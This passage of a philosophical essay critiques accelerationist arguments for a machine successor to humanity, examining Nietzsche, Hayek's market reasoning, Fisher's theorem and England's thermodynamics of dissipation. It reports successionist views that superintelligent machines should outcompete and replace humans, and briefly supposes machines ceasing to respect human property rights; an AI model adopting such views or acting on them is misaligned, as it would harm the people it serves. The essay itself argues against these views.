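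Equating the will to power with a death drive is harder to defend. Nietzsche admired people who could affirm life along with its worst suffering, and he thought the wish for nothingness was a symptom of exhaustion. In another late note he calls "the yearning for nonentity" the denial of tragic wisdom. Land's delight in extinction looks closer to what Nietzsche opposed than to what he recommended.

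### Nietzsche against Darwin

Nietzsche rejects the argument that whoever wins the struggle for life must be superior. In a section of *Twilight of the Idols* headed "Anti-Darwin", he says that the struggle for existence is "asserted rather than proved". He thinks it occurs only as an exception, because nature is mostly abundant and wasteful, and that when creatures do struggle, it is for power. Even if the struggle for existence is real, he says, it produces the opposite of what Darwin's followers hope for. "The weak prevail over the strong again and again", because there are more of them and they are cleverer.

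Nietzsche's objection fails as biology. In Darwin's theory, fitter organisms are those better able to survive and leave offspring in their surroundings, so if Nietzsche's "weak" regularly do so, they are the fitter ones. *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor* warns that assessing his criticisms of Darwin requires distinguishing evolution in general from Darwin's theory of natural selection. Nietzsche could believe that species change and still deny that selection improves them.

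But the error in his biology does not damage his point about value. He argues that the creatures that win are often not the ones worth admiring, which counts against anyone who infers a machine's worth from its victory. In a note about great men he goes further and denies that their greatness lies in any effect they produce, even "the shattering of both hemispheres". In *Ecce Homo*, the autobiography he wrote in 1888, he complained that "scholarly oxen" had suspected him of Darwinism because of the word *Übermensch*.

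"Anti-Darwin" is even harder to reconcile with Land's ranking of intelligence above everything else. Nietzsche says there that the weak are more intelligent because they need to be, and that "whoever has strength dispenses with the spirit". By spirit he means patience, cunning, pretence, self-control and mimicry. A superintelligence that outwitted humanity by such means would have won the way Nietzsche says the weak do. A few paragraphs later he praises the most spiritual people, if they are also the most courageous, for honouring life because it opposes them, so he did not despise the intellect, but he did not rank creatures by intelligence alone.

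The accelerationists read Nietzsche correctly on self-preservation. He writes in *Beyond Good and Evil* that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the indirect results. He would not have accepted "humans might die out" as a conclusive objection to anything. But if survival is not what makes a life good, outlasting humanity does not make a machine better.

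### Breeding and rank

Social Darwinists could find plenty of support in Nietzsche's own writing. In 1895 Alexander Tille, a German writer who wanted to base ethics on natural selection, published *From Darwin to Nietzsche*. In *Twilight of the Idols* Nietzsche says that a person's worth depends on whether he represents the ascending or the descending line of life, and he calls someone on the descending line a "parasite" on those who have turned out well. He wants physicians to take responsibility for pushing aside "degenerating life" when deciding who may have children, who may be born and who may live. In the note on levelling he calls for the breeding of a stronger race, and in another note he says that most people have no right to life.

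Nietzsche's word *Züchtung* is the ordinary German term for breeding animals and plants. Obsolete Capitalism points out that Daniel W. Smith, who translated Klossowski's book into English, wrote "training" where Kaufmann has "breeding", which makes the idea cultural rather than biological. But in *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche distinguishes taming "the beast man", which he thinks only makes people sick, from rearing a particular type of man, and he insists on the zoological terms for both. "Training" also cannot explain the passage on physicians, because the unborn cannot be trained. His defenders cannot blame his sister for these passages, since he prepared the book for publication himself.

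Nietzsche shared the social Darwinists' contempt for people they considered unfit, but not their confidence that competition would weed such people out. He sneered at "tea-grocers à la Spencer", a reference to Herbert Spencer, the British philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest". Because he thought the weak usually win, he wanted someone to intervene for the strong. Such intervention is no more humane than competition, and a government that attempted it could do terrible harm. But his view cannot support an argument for letting markets and machines determine who prevails.

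### The overhuman and the posthuman

Philosophers have argued over the related question of whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of transhumanism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to exceed their present physical and mental limits, and many of them call a being that has far exceeded those limits "posthuman". Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, wrote in 2005 that the movement had only "surface-level similarities" with Nietzsche's vision. Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the posthuman and the overhuman are alike at a fundamental level. He added that Nietzsche, whose Zarathustra calls the overhuman "the meaning of the earth", gave the overhuman an importance that transhumanism seems to lack.

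Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom and argued that the differences are essential. Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism, sided with Sorgner. *Nietzsche and European posthumanisms*, an editorial in the journal that carried the debate, notes that Sorgner had left open whether transhumanists were knowingly influenced by Nietzsche. More answered in *The overhuman in the transhuman* that Nietzsche influenced transhumanist ideas directly. More is a good source on this, at least about his own ideas, but a thinker can inspire a movement that misunderstands him, so his evidence does not settle whether the two ideals are the same.

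In *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real*, Bill Hibbard regards the overhuman as a limit that human progress can never reach and posthumans as the next stages of that progress. If he is right, nobody could build an overhuman. Keith Ansell-Pearson, who taught philosophy at Warwick when Land was there, had raised a broader objection in *Viroid Life* (1997). He criticised writers who present technology as the next step in evolutionary progress, because evolution has no goal and Nietzsche's thought does not justify giving it one.

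In *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) answered his critics and defended the kinship between Nietzsche's thought and the posthuman as "some transhumanists" describe it. Even if he is right, and the kinship is close, it does not justify replacing humanity with machines. Transhumanists mostly hope that people will become posthuman by changing themselves or their descendants, and, as with Gandhi's pill, wanting such a change is no reason to let a machine take one's place.

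Zarathustra also describes overcoming as a change within a person. In his first speech after the prologue, he describes a spirit that first carries inherited duties like a camel, then refuses them like a lion, and finally creates new values like a child. The same spirit goes through all three changes, so replacing humans with machines would not be overcoming in this sense.

A successionist can answer with the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where Zarathustra says that man is great because he is "a bridge and not an end", and that he loves the person who "works and invents to build a house for the overman" and is willing to perish for it. Some AI researchers could take this as a description of their job. The passage is the best support successionists have in Nietzsche, and it does show that he could admire people who sacrifice themselves for something higher. But Zarathustra is praising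 people who choose to perish themselves, and the engineers who build a superintelligence would be making that choice for everyone else.

### Whether Nietzsche wanted a successor to humanity

Vincent Lê, who published a book on Land in 2025, makes Land seem closer to Nietzsche. In *The no-human future* he argues that a wish to attack human narcissism motivated all of Land's political shifts. On this reading, people imagine that the universe revolves around them, and the prospect of superintelligence shows them how limited their minds are. Nietzsche attacks the same vanity in *Twilight of the Idols*. He says that people find beautiful whatever reflects their own image, and he wonders how man might look to "a higher judge of beauty".

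Yet Nietzsche adds that a species cannot help affirming itself in this way, and later in the same chapter he writes that man's reality "will eternally justify him". He wanted to cure people of their vanity, which does not require them to die out. Land may not have escaped that vanity himself. A reader commenting on *Capitalism as Singularity*, a post by Lê, suspects that even Land's terms are too anthropomorphic and that "intelligence" is biased towards a human view of the world. The idea that the cosmos strives towards intelligence does seem to attribute a philosopher's ambitions to it.

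Nietzsche comes closer to the successionists in a note on why the weak triumph. He says that permanence has no value in itself, and that a shorter life for the species would be preferable if it were "richer in creations", but he means human creations. In another note from the same period, he imagines a global economy that uses mankind as clockwork with ever smaller wheels. He thinks this machinery needs a higher type of person to give it a meaning, and would otherwise only lower the value of man. Land's capital, which "grows in order to grow", is such machinery without the higher type of person.

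Nietzsche addressed the question of succession directly in *The Antichrist*, also written in 1888. He asks what type of human people should breed and will as higher in value. He sets aside the question of what should succeed mankind in the sequence of living beings, because "man is an end". This is still an ugly programme, but it is meant for humans. Accelerationists can fairly cite Nietzsche against people who think that comfort and survival are all that matter. To claim his support for a machine successor, they would have to show that the machine would create values worth having, and by his own account its victory would not show this.

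## The argument from free markets

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, thought that an economy works best when nobody directs it as a whole. He was arguing against socialist planning, but accelerationists have used his argument to oppose the regulation of AI. In its strongest form, their argument starts from the claim that markets use more knowledge than any official could have, and that the institutions behind them have outlasted many rivals. Accelerationists add that the market is itself an intelligence, so a government that regulates AI is a less intelligent system overruling a more intelligent one.

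### Hayek on prices and inherited rules

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of knowledge that is spread among many people. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot cannot pass all of it to a central office in time. Statistics do not solve the problem, because they leave out the small differences that matter to a particular decision.

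Hayek used tin as an example of how prices convey information. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so the people who use it cut back or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and their users also adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although hardly any of them know why it became scarcer. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that sends each person only what they need to know.

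More than forty years later, Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that nobody designed the rules that make trade possible, such as private property, contract and commercial honesty. These practices spread because they allowed the groups that stumbled on them to support more people and take in outsiders. Hayek called this cultural evolution. It is much faster than biological evolution because people learn rules by imitation instead of inheriting them through genes. He concluded that anyone who wants to reform long-established rules bears the burden of proof. The philosopher W. W. Bartley helped the ailing Hayek finish the book, and a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that some people question how much of it is Hayek's own.

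### The market as a superior intelligence

Verdon and bayeslord view capitalism as a form of intelligence because they see companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people. They think these meta-organisms compete for resources, which tend to go to the ones that are useful to civilisation. They derive this picture from a theory about physics, but their case against regulation does not depend on that theory.

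Verdon and bayeslord argue that officials work from crude models of an economy that is too chaotic to predict. Officials also see only part of it, because information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy. In their view, even total surveillance would not help, since officials would still have to describe what they saw in terms humans can understand. They add that corruption at the top harms everyone below, and that officials like uniformity because it makes society easier to control, even though uniform societies adapt badly. They conclude that when a new technology appears, people should find its uses through the free market.

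Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and cites Hayek's knowledge problem. He thinks any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But he expects humans to benefit. He predicts higher wages, lower prices and a population that could grow to 50 billion or more, and he agrees with the economist Julian Simon that people are "the ultimate resource". He trusts the market because he thinks it is good for people, so he would have no reason to trust a market that replaced them. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, care about the growth of civilisation whether or not humans are part of it.

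Even if the market is an intelligence, that does not mean governments should defer to it. A market may be far better than any official at allocating tin, but a regulator deciding whether a laboratory may release a dangerous system faces a different problem. The orthogonality thesis also implies that being good at solving problems does not guarantee having the right goals. Accelerationists therefore need to show that markets reward what people have reason to want.

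Hayek's argument also applies better to some kinds of knowledge than to others. He accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although he thought choosing them would be difficult. Experts can test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that is largely a scientific question. But how thousands of businesses could use the same model is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, and a regulator who tried to determine those uses in advance would probably do it badly.

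Superintelligence also poses a problem for accelerationists because Hayek's case for markets depends on the limits of any single mind. If a superintelligence could overcome those limits, its planning might work better than a market, and his case for markets would weaken. If it could not, accelerationists have overestimated its abilities. They can reply that there will be many superintelligences, each with its own local knowledge, trading with one another. That would preserve Hayek's argument, but it is a prediction about AI that his economics does not support.

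### Fisher's theorem and three growing firms

Verdon and bayeslord appeal to the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, to show why variety matters. They take it to mean that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here is roughly how fast something multiplies, and variance measures how widely fitness differs across the population. They infer that regulation slows progress by making firms more alike.

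Take three firms of equal size that grow at 0, 5 and 10 per cent a year. Their average growth rate is 5 per cent. After one year their sizes are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, which makes 3.15 in total. The faster firms now count for more, so the average, weighted by size, is

(0 × 1.00 + 5 × 1.05 + 10 × 1.10) ÷ 3.15 ≈ 5.16 per cent.

The average growth rate has risen by about 0.16 percentage points, even though no firm has changed its own rate. We get the same answer from the formula in *Host–parasite coevolution*, a paper on how parasites and their hosts evolve together, which divides the variance in fitness by the mean. The three firms multiply by 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, so the variance is about 0.00167 and the mean is 1.05, which gives about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. If all three had grown at 5 per cent, the average would have stayed at 5 per cent.

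This part of the accelerationist argument is correct, but selection raises average growth regardless of why the third firm grows fastest. The firm may have the best product, or it may save money by dumping its waste in a river.

The average can also fall while selection is pushing it up. Suppose the third firm's pollution lowers every firm's growth by one percentage point. Selection still adds 0.16 points, but the average is now 4.16 per cent, which is lower than at the start. *The purpose of adaptation* gives a biological example in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours and so become more common. As selfishness spreads, everyone's surroundings get worse and average fitness falls. The paper credits the population geneticist George Price with clarifying that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change due to selection. Fisher expected a worsening environment to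 cancel much of the gain.

According to *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, mathematical population geneticists now mostly agree that Fisher's theorem is true but that no one has yet found any biological significance in it. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a modified version in which variance determines how fast the mix of competing types changes. This gives Verdon and bayeslord some support, because a varied population can change faster, but the change may be for the worse.

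Competition also reduces the variety they value. If the three firms kept growing at their original rates for fifty years, the fastest would make up about 90 per cent of the total, leaving much less variance for selection to act on. New firms can restore it, but only if the dominant one cannot keep them out. Anyone who values variety therefore has a reason to support laws against monopoly and to worry about a single superintelligence that defeats all its rivals.

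### The rules that markets need

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek rejected a "dogmatic laissez-faire attitude" and argued that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework. He opposed controls on prices and quantities because they stop prices from reflecting how scarce things are. But he thought that a government could ban poisonous substances or limit working hours without damaging competition, provided the rules applied equally to all producers. He thought it should do so if the benefits outweighed the disadvantages.

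A law requiring every AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities would be a rule of this kind. An office that decided how many models each company could train, and who could buy them, would be much closer to the planning that Hayek opposed. Hayek also explains in the book that when people know the rules in advance, they are free to pursue their own ends within them. General rules also avoid much of Verdon and bayeslord's objection about chaos, because a government can set a rule such as a speed limit without predicting where anyone will drive.

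Accelerationists can answer that nobody yet knows which tests would reveal a dangerous AI. A regulator might keep changing the rules, or decide each case separately, and so gain something like a planner's power. This is a good reason to object to a badly drafted law, but on Hayek's view people still have to judge whether each rule does more good than harm, which his argument about knowledge does not settle in advance.

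Hayek also had human purposes in mind when he described the economic problem, in his 1945 essay, as how best to use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices are useful because they help people with different aims coordinate their plans. *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right* argues that the cult of a technocapital singularity reverses what Hayek called the "religion of the engineers", so that people worship markets and AI instead of the state.

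Hayek's theory of cultural evolution does not clearly support accelerationists either. Whitman, in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, reports a common charge that Hayek, like the social Darwinists, assumed that whatever evolves is desirable. Hayek denied this, writing that cockroaches have also survived for a long time, and that he claimed no moral value for them or for the results of cultural selection. The Cato Institute's reviewer quotes a harsher remark, that "not even all existing lives have a moral claim to preservation", and asks whether Hayek would accept whatever evolution produced. Even if he would, he put the burden of proof on people who want to discard established institutions, and handing civilisation to machines would discard more of them than any socialist proposed to.

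Markets also depend on the governments that accelerationists want to keep out of the way. Hayek thought that no advanced civilisation had developed without a government whose chief aim was to protect private property. C4SS's *Hayek’s Fatal Conceit*, a left-libertarian critique, goes further, arguing that capitalism itself needed "centrally directed social engineering" to get started. If so, the market was never a natural intelligence that politics later interfered with. In a footnote, Verdon and bayeslord suggest that many "network states", new jurisdictions with different systems of government, could compete for members and capital. People could leave a badly governed one. But each would still need to make and enforce laws, and leaving would not protect anyone from an AI that caused harm across borders.

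### Purchasing power and unpriced harms

Prices reflect what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want something. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, and a rich man offers $500 for it to treat a minor complaint while a poor woman offers $50, all she has, to save her child. In a properly functioning market, the rich man gets the drug because he bid more, even though it would have done more good for the child.

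Andreessen would reply that markets make the poor richer by lowering prices, and that profits are compatible with a welfare system that protects vulnerable people. This is a reasonable answer, because a government can give the woman money without setting the price of the drug. But giving her money means taxing some people to help others, so a market absolutist cannot make this argument.

Markets also fail when someone can harm others without compensating them. Hayek gave the smoke and noise of factories and some effects of deforestation as examples. He wrote that competition works well only if owners suffer for all the damage their property causes, and that governments may have to regulate directly where no law can arrange this.

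AI could be an extreme case. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn $100 million by releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a hundred times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and the release looks like a good investment. A government could require insurance, which would make the company pay for more of the risk, but no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

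The accelerationists' best reply is that regulators fail too. Officials get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, and companies can persuade them to write rules that keep out competitors. Andreessen lists such "regulatory capture" among his enemies, along with monopolies and cartels. He also blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power. The New Atlantis reports a suspicion that large AI laboratories welcome regulation for strategic reasons. It adds that e/acc's founders say they support AI safety work, and that bayeslord wants "the power hungry" to lose.

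Comparing actual markets with perfect regulators would be unfair, and a government with sole control of superintelligence might be more dangerous than several competing companies. But private companies can also concentrate power. Hayek described monopoly as a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, because organised industries do the planning. If a few laboratories decide how everyone will live with superintelligence, most people with local knowledge will have no say. Verdon and bayeslord's warning about corruption at the top of a hierarchy would apply to those laboratories too.

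### When humans are no longer the customers

These arguments all assume that people have money to spend. Most people get it by working, and superintelligent machines might do almost any job better and more cheaply. Andreessen answers that the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology. Under this principle, even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest from others.

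Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine gives up one report for every meal it cooks, but the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Both gain if the person cooks and trades each meal for, say, half a report.

The principle shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that the person will earn enough to live on. The machine could cook in three minutes the five meals that take the person an hour. If anyone can hire another such machine for $2 an hour, those meals cost 10 cents to make, and nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for an hour's cooking. Andreessen points out that technology has raised wages for 300 years, but during that time machines still needed people to work with them. That history is a poor guide to what will happen to wages if machines stop needing people.

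If people owned the machines, they might live on profits instead of wages. They would still be customers, and companies would still compete to serve them. This is the best defense of Andreessen's optimism, but it would require either widespread ownership or governments that shared out the proceeds. The machines would also have to keep respecting human property rights, even if they became able to ignore them.

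If AI systems came to own property and trade mainly with one another, prices could still work as Hayek described. A shortage of tin would still raise its price, and machines would use less of it, but they would be using it for their own purposes. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that, for a consistent accelerationist, human wants are already subordinate to those of the "techno-capitalist meta-organism", so an economy of superintelligences would be nothing new. But today people can make a company lose money by refusing to buy its product. They would lose that influence if they had no money and nothing to sell.

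Someone could still defend this economy by arguing that the machines' interests matter. That argument would need evidence that the machines have interests and a reason to let those interests displace ours, and Hayek's defence of markets provides neither. He judged rules of trade largely by how many people they kept alive, and by that standard a market in which people starved would have failed, however fast it grew.

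## The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord are applying a theory about energy when they call capitalism a form of intelligence. They think physics favours matter that gets better at using energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are all examples. The theory uses two ideas from thermodynamics, the study of heat and work. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, like the energy in petrol or sunlight. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and it rises when free energy turns into waste heat, a process physicists call dissipation.

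Verdon and bayeslord wrote their argument as loose notes, but its steps go roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Futures that contain such matter are therefore exponentially more probable than other futures.
3. Living things are matter of this kind. They replicate because more organisms dissipate energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
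4. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because an intelligent creature can spot patterns that help it get resources. Companies, states and civilisations are versions on a larger scale.
5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
7. Intelligence should move to non-biological hosts, since most free energy lies beyond the solar system and minds will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

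For step 1 they cite Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 2010s, who called the tendency "dissipative adaptation". For step 2 they cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks" theorem, a name that combines two closely related results. Gavin Crooks's result is the relevant one here.

### A process and its exact reverse

In 1999 Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, studied small systems that exchange heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while something outside pushes on them. One example is a gas in a cylinder with a moving piston. His proof starts from this relation:

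P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

P(forward) is the probability that the system, starting from a given state, follows a particular path. P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards when the outside push also runs backwards. *Q* is the heat the system releases into its surroundings on the forward path, and *T* is the temperature of those surroundings, measured from absolute zero. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *e* is about 2.718.

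Suppose a molecule changes shape and releases 10 *kT* of heat, about half of what a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Even this tiny amount makes the change *e*^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than its exact reverse. Experiments support this relation. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, researchers used laser beams to pull single RNA molecules open and let them refold, and the work they measured in the two directions matched Crooks's prediction.

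Step 2 does not follow from this, because the relation compares a change only with its own reverse. If the molecule has a one in a million chance of changing shape in the next hour, the reverse has a chance of about one in 22 billion, and probably neither will happen. Another change that dissipates no heat might have a one in ten chance, making it 100,000 times more likely than the first.

The relation also does not specify how fast a process happens. Burning a book releases vastly more than 10 *kT* and has never been observed to reverse. Yet a book can sit on a shelf for centuries without burning, because paper needs a flame to ignite it.

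### England's bound on self-replication

England used the same reasoning to work out the minimum that an organism must dissipate to copy itself. He posted the argument as a preprint, England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, and published it the next year. The physicist Artemy Kolchinsky gives the main result as

Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Here Δ*s* is the total entropy, in units of *k*, that a replicator produces when it copies itself once, *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and *δ* is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. The natural logarithm, ln, reverses the exponential in Crooks's relation. Replicators that copy themselves quickly and rarely turn back into their ingredients therefore have to produce more entropy per copy.

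England applied this to an RNA molecule that could copy itself in about an hour and would last about four years. Its lifetime was therefore about 35,000 times its copying time. He used the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 10.5, to calculate that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The actual reaction released about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so its minimum would be 16, more than the reaction can supply. England concluded that DNA could not copy itself as quickly by the same reaction, which fits with other evidence that RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

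This result concerns the least that a replicator can dissipate. A replicator that dissipates ten times the minimum need not grow any faster, just as a car with a leaking tank uses more petrol without going further. England himself found it remarkable how little chemical energy bacteria waste when they copy themselves, whereas step 3 says they replicate because it lets them dissipate more.

Physicists disagree about how much the bound explains. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's starting relation another way and judged that it rested on "serious physical ideas". But *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky 2024) argues that the bound does not limit how fast real organisms grow and die. Dead bacteria decay into substances other than the sugar and oxygen they grew from. Because this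 decay is not the reverse of growth, thermodynamics sets no general relation between the two rates.

Kolchinsky puts the actual death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, less than a cell dissipates by using one molecule of ATP. England estimates that a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion units. The inequality is true, but we can learn almost nothing about bacteria from a minimum more than 40 billion times smaller than England's estimate, and we are even less likely to learn anything about civilisations from it.

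### What makes an outcome likely

The better source for steps 1 and 2 is a later paper that, unlike Crooks's, compares two different outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes, A and B, a system is more likely to reach in a given time while an outside source keeps feeding it energy. Their answer, in simplified notation, is

ln(*P*A/*P*B) ≈ Δln *Ω* + Δln *R* + Δ*Ψ* − Δ*Φ*

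*P*A and *P*B are the probabilities of outcomes A and B, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. *Ω* is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. *R* is the probability that the system returns to its starting state if everything runs in reverse, which is high when there are no large barriers between the two states. *Ψ* is the average heat the system dissipates on the way to the outcome, in units of *kT*, and *Φ* corrects for how much that heat varies between attempts.

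If A dissipates 10 units more than B and the two are otherwise equal, A is about 22,000 times more likely. This must be roughly what Verdon and bayeslord mean when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" dissipation. But the other terms also affect the likelihood exponentially. If high barriers make *R* about 3 million times smaller for A, the total falls by 15 to −5, and A is about 150 times less likely than B despite the extra heat. Perunov and his colleagues therefore say we should not expect a system to follow the path that dissipates the most.

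They do give a reason to expect some adaptation. Clumps of particles absorb more energy when their shape suits whatever is driving them, just as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's natural rhythm. The absorbed energy can carry a clump over a barrier and then escape as heat, leaving the clump without the energy to go back. Over time, such changes may accumulate, even in matter that cannot reproduce. So Verdon and bayeslord have some basis for treating evolution as one case of something wider. But the paper's argument is theoretical and illustrated by very simple models, and *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) still describes dissipative adaptation as "somewhat controversial".

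In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), published years before e/acc existed, England also warned that a history of absorbing energy does not guarantee that a system will go on absorbing it. Sometimes, he wrote, the most likely outcome is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A wine glass that absorbs the energy of a singer's note may shatter, and its pieces no longer resonate. He concluded that we cannot generally assume that dissipation increases over time, as it would have to in an endlessly growing civilisation.

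### From a dish of molecules to the universe

The most detailed reply to Verdon and bayeslord on the physics is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay finds no fundamental mistake in England's derivation but objects to using it for the whole universe. The theory applies to a system that has an outside source of energy and surroundings that absorb its heat. The Earth meets these conditions because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy.

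Even if Verdon and bayeslord limited their claim to the Earth, where people have to decide about AI, the theory would predict very little. The essay points out that Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The difference lies in details of chemistry and temperature that England's equation does not supply. Sunlight that misses a tree also turns into heat when it hits the soil, so the tree may add little or nothing to total dissipation.

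One reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* challenged its example of the tree, thinking that a tree does dissipate more than bare soil. The author replied that it depends on factors such as the colour of the soil. Another reader suggested looking for smaller systems in which structure clearly increases dissipation, such as a patch of air that sunlight would otherwise pass straight through. Such systems probably exist, but anyone who wants to predict the future would then have to find out which systems they are, because the claim that "the universe favours it" would not be enough to make a prediction.

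Black holes are the universe's main producers of entropy. The essay cites an estimate that the supermassive ones contain more than 10^20 times as much entropy as all the stars. If maximising entropy were the goal, throwing a planet into a black hole would be better than filling the planet with intelligent machines. The author also imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of a galaxy and moves one black hole to stop it colliding with another. Preventing that merger would avert more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many billions of years. A smarter civilisation can therefore leave the universe with less entropy than it would otherwise have had.

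### Whether intelligence dissipates the most

A forest fire dissipates energy without thinking. An electric kettle runs on about 2,000 watts and a human brain on about 20, so the kettle dissipates a hundred times as much power. Step 4 therefore needs some reason to think that intelligence leads to more dissipation overall.

The best reason to accept the argument from thermodynamics is that intelligent creatures can release energy that nothing else would. No fire can release the energy inside a uranium nucleus, but people worked out how to split the nucleus, and machines might one day collect the light of distant stars. Intelligence can also reduce dissipation. Engineers replace old light bulbs with ones that give the same light and less heat, and people sometimes decide to leave coal in the ground. Whether an intelligent creature increases or reduces dissipation depends on what it wants,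 so the argument depends on the question of goals that Land and his critics disputed.

Verdon and bayeslord also switch from entropy to utility partway through their argument. Near the start of their notes, adapted matter captures free energy in order to "convert it to more entropy". Later, when they discuss the will of the universe, successful civilisations are "converting it to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity that rises whether a power station is running a hospital or heating an empty building. Utility means usefulness to someone, and Crooks's and England's equations include no measure of it. At most, these equations imply that the universe favours entropy, so they don't support the claim that it favours useful or flourishing civilisations.

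### Following the "will of the universe"

Even if steps 1 to 5 were correct, step 6 would need another premise, since we can't infer what we ought to do merely from what tends to happen. A reader commenting on the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to return its nutrients to the ecosystem. Few people would accept this as a reason to refuse treatment, even if the doctor described the nitrogen cycle accurately.

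It is also odd to urge people to obey a law of physics. The LessWrong author remarks that someone thrown out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If thermodynamics made larger and smarter civilisations inevitable, e/acc would not need to campaign for them. Verdon and bayeslord can answer that they are describing a bias, which people can help or hinder. That would explain their activism, but it also means that people who want to slow AI down, for example by having a government close a data centre, are not defying physics either.

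The engineering point in step 7 is reasonable. Human bodies cope badly with space, and machines may be the only practical way to reach other stars. But people could send machines to collect energy and still preserve the human species at home. Only someone who already wanted as much intelligence as possible, whatever it was made of, would conclude from the location of free energy that minds should leave biology behind.

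Some of the case for e/acc does not depend on physics. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who want to shrink the economy or who expect AI to end in disaster. Someone can agree that such pessimism does harm, and want more energy and faster research, without believing that the universe has a will. But because this defence is about making human life better, it gives no reason to welcome a future without humans, whereas the thermodynamic argument seemed to give one.

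### Whether conscious machines would win

If machines do replace humans, it matters whether the machines are conscious. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. A civilisation of zombies might build and discover a great deal, but nobody in it would enjoy any of it. Verdon and bayeslord tell their readers not to worry about this, because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious forms of intelligence.

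They do not explain what the disadvantage would be. Earlier in the notes, they suggest that consciousness appears by itself, in "a simple phase transition" like water freezing, once intelligence passes a certain scale. If that were true, highly intelligent zombies could not exist and conscious machines would not have to outcompete them. If such zombies can exist, we need to know what consciousness would add to a machine's ability to survive, get energy or make copies of itself.

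Thermodynamics cannot show whether a machine is conscious, because its equations have terms for heat, temperature and probabilities but none for experience. If two machines did the same things and released the same heat, but only one was conscious, neither Crooks's relation nor England's bound would favour one over the other. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016) reports that England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.

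A better argument for their conclusion comes from biology. Brains use a lot of energy, and evolution would probably not have kept consciousness in animals if it did nothing for them. It may help them combine information or deal with new situations, and any sufficiently capable machine may need it for the same reasons. This is a serious possibility, but engineers don't have to work with nerve cells as evolution did, and they may find a different method that works better, just as aeroplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. If machines without consciousness could get the same benefits using less energy, competition would favour them.

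The LessWrong author similarly warns that the best replicator of any kind might be a "mindless paperclipper". Someone who cares about consciousness would want to find out which machines have it before letting them take over, rather than leave the outcome to competition. Verdon and bayeslord hope that "the light of consciousness" will spread to the stars, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to know which machines are conscious.

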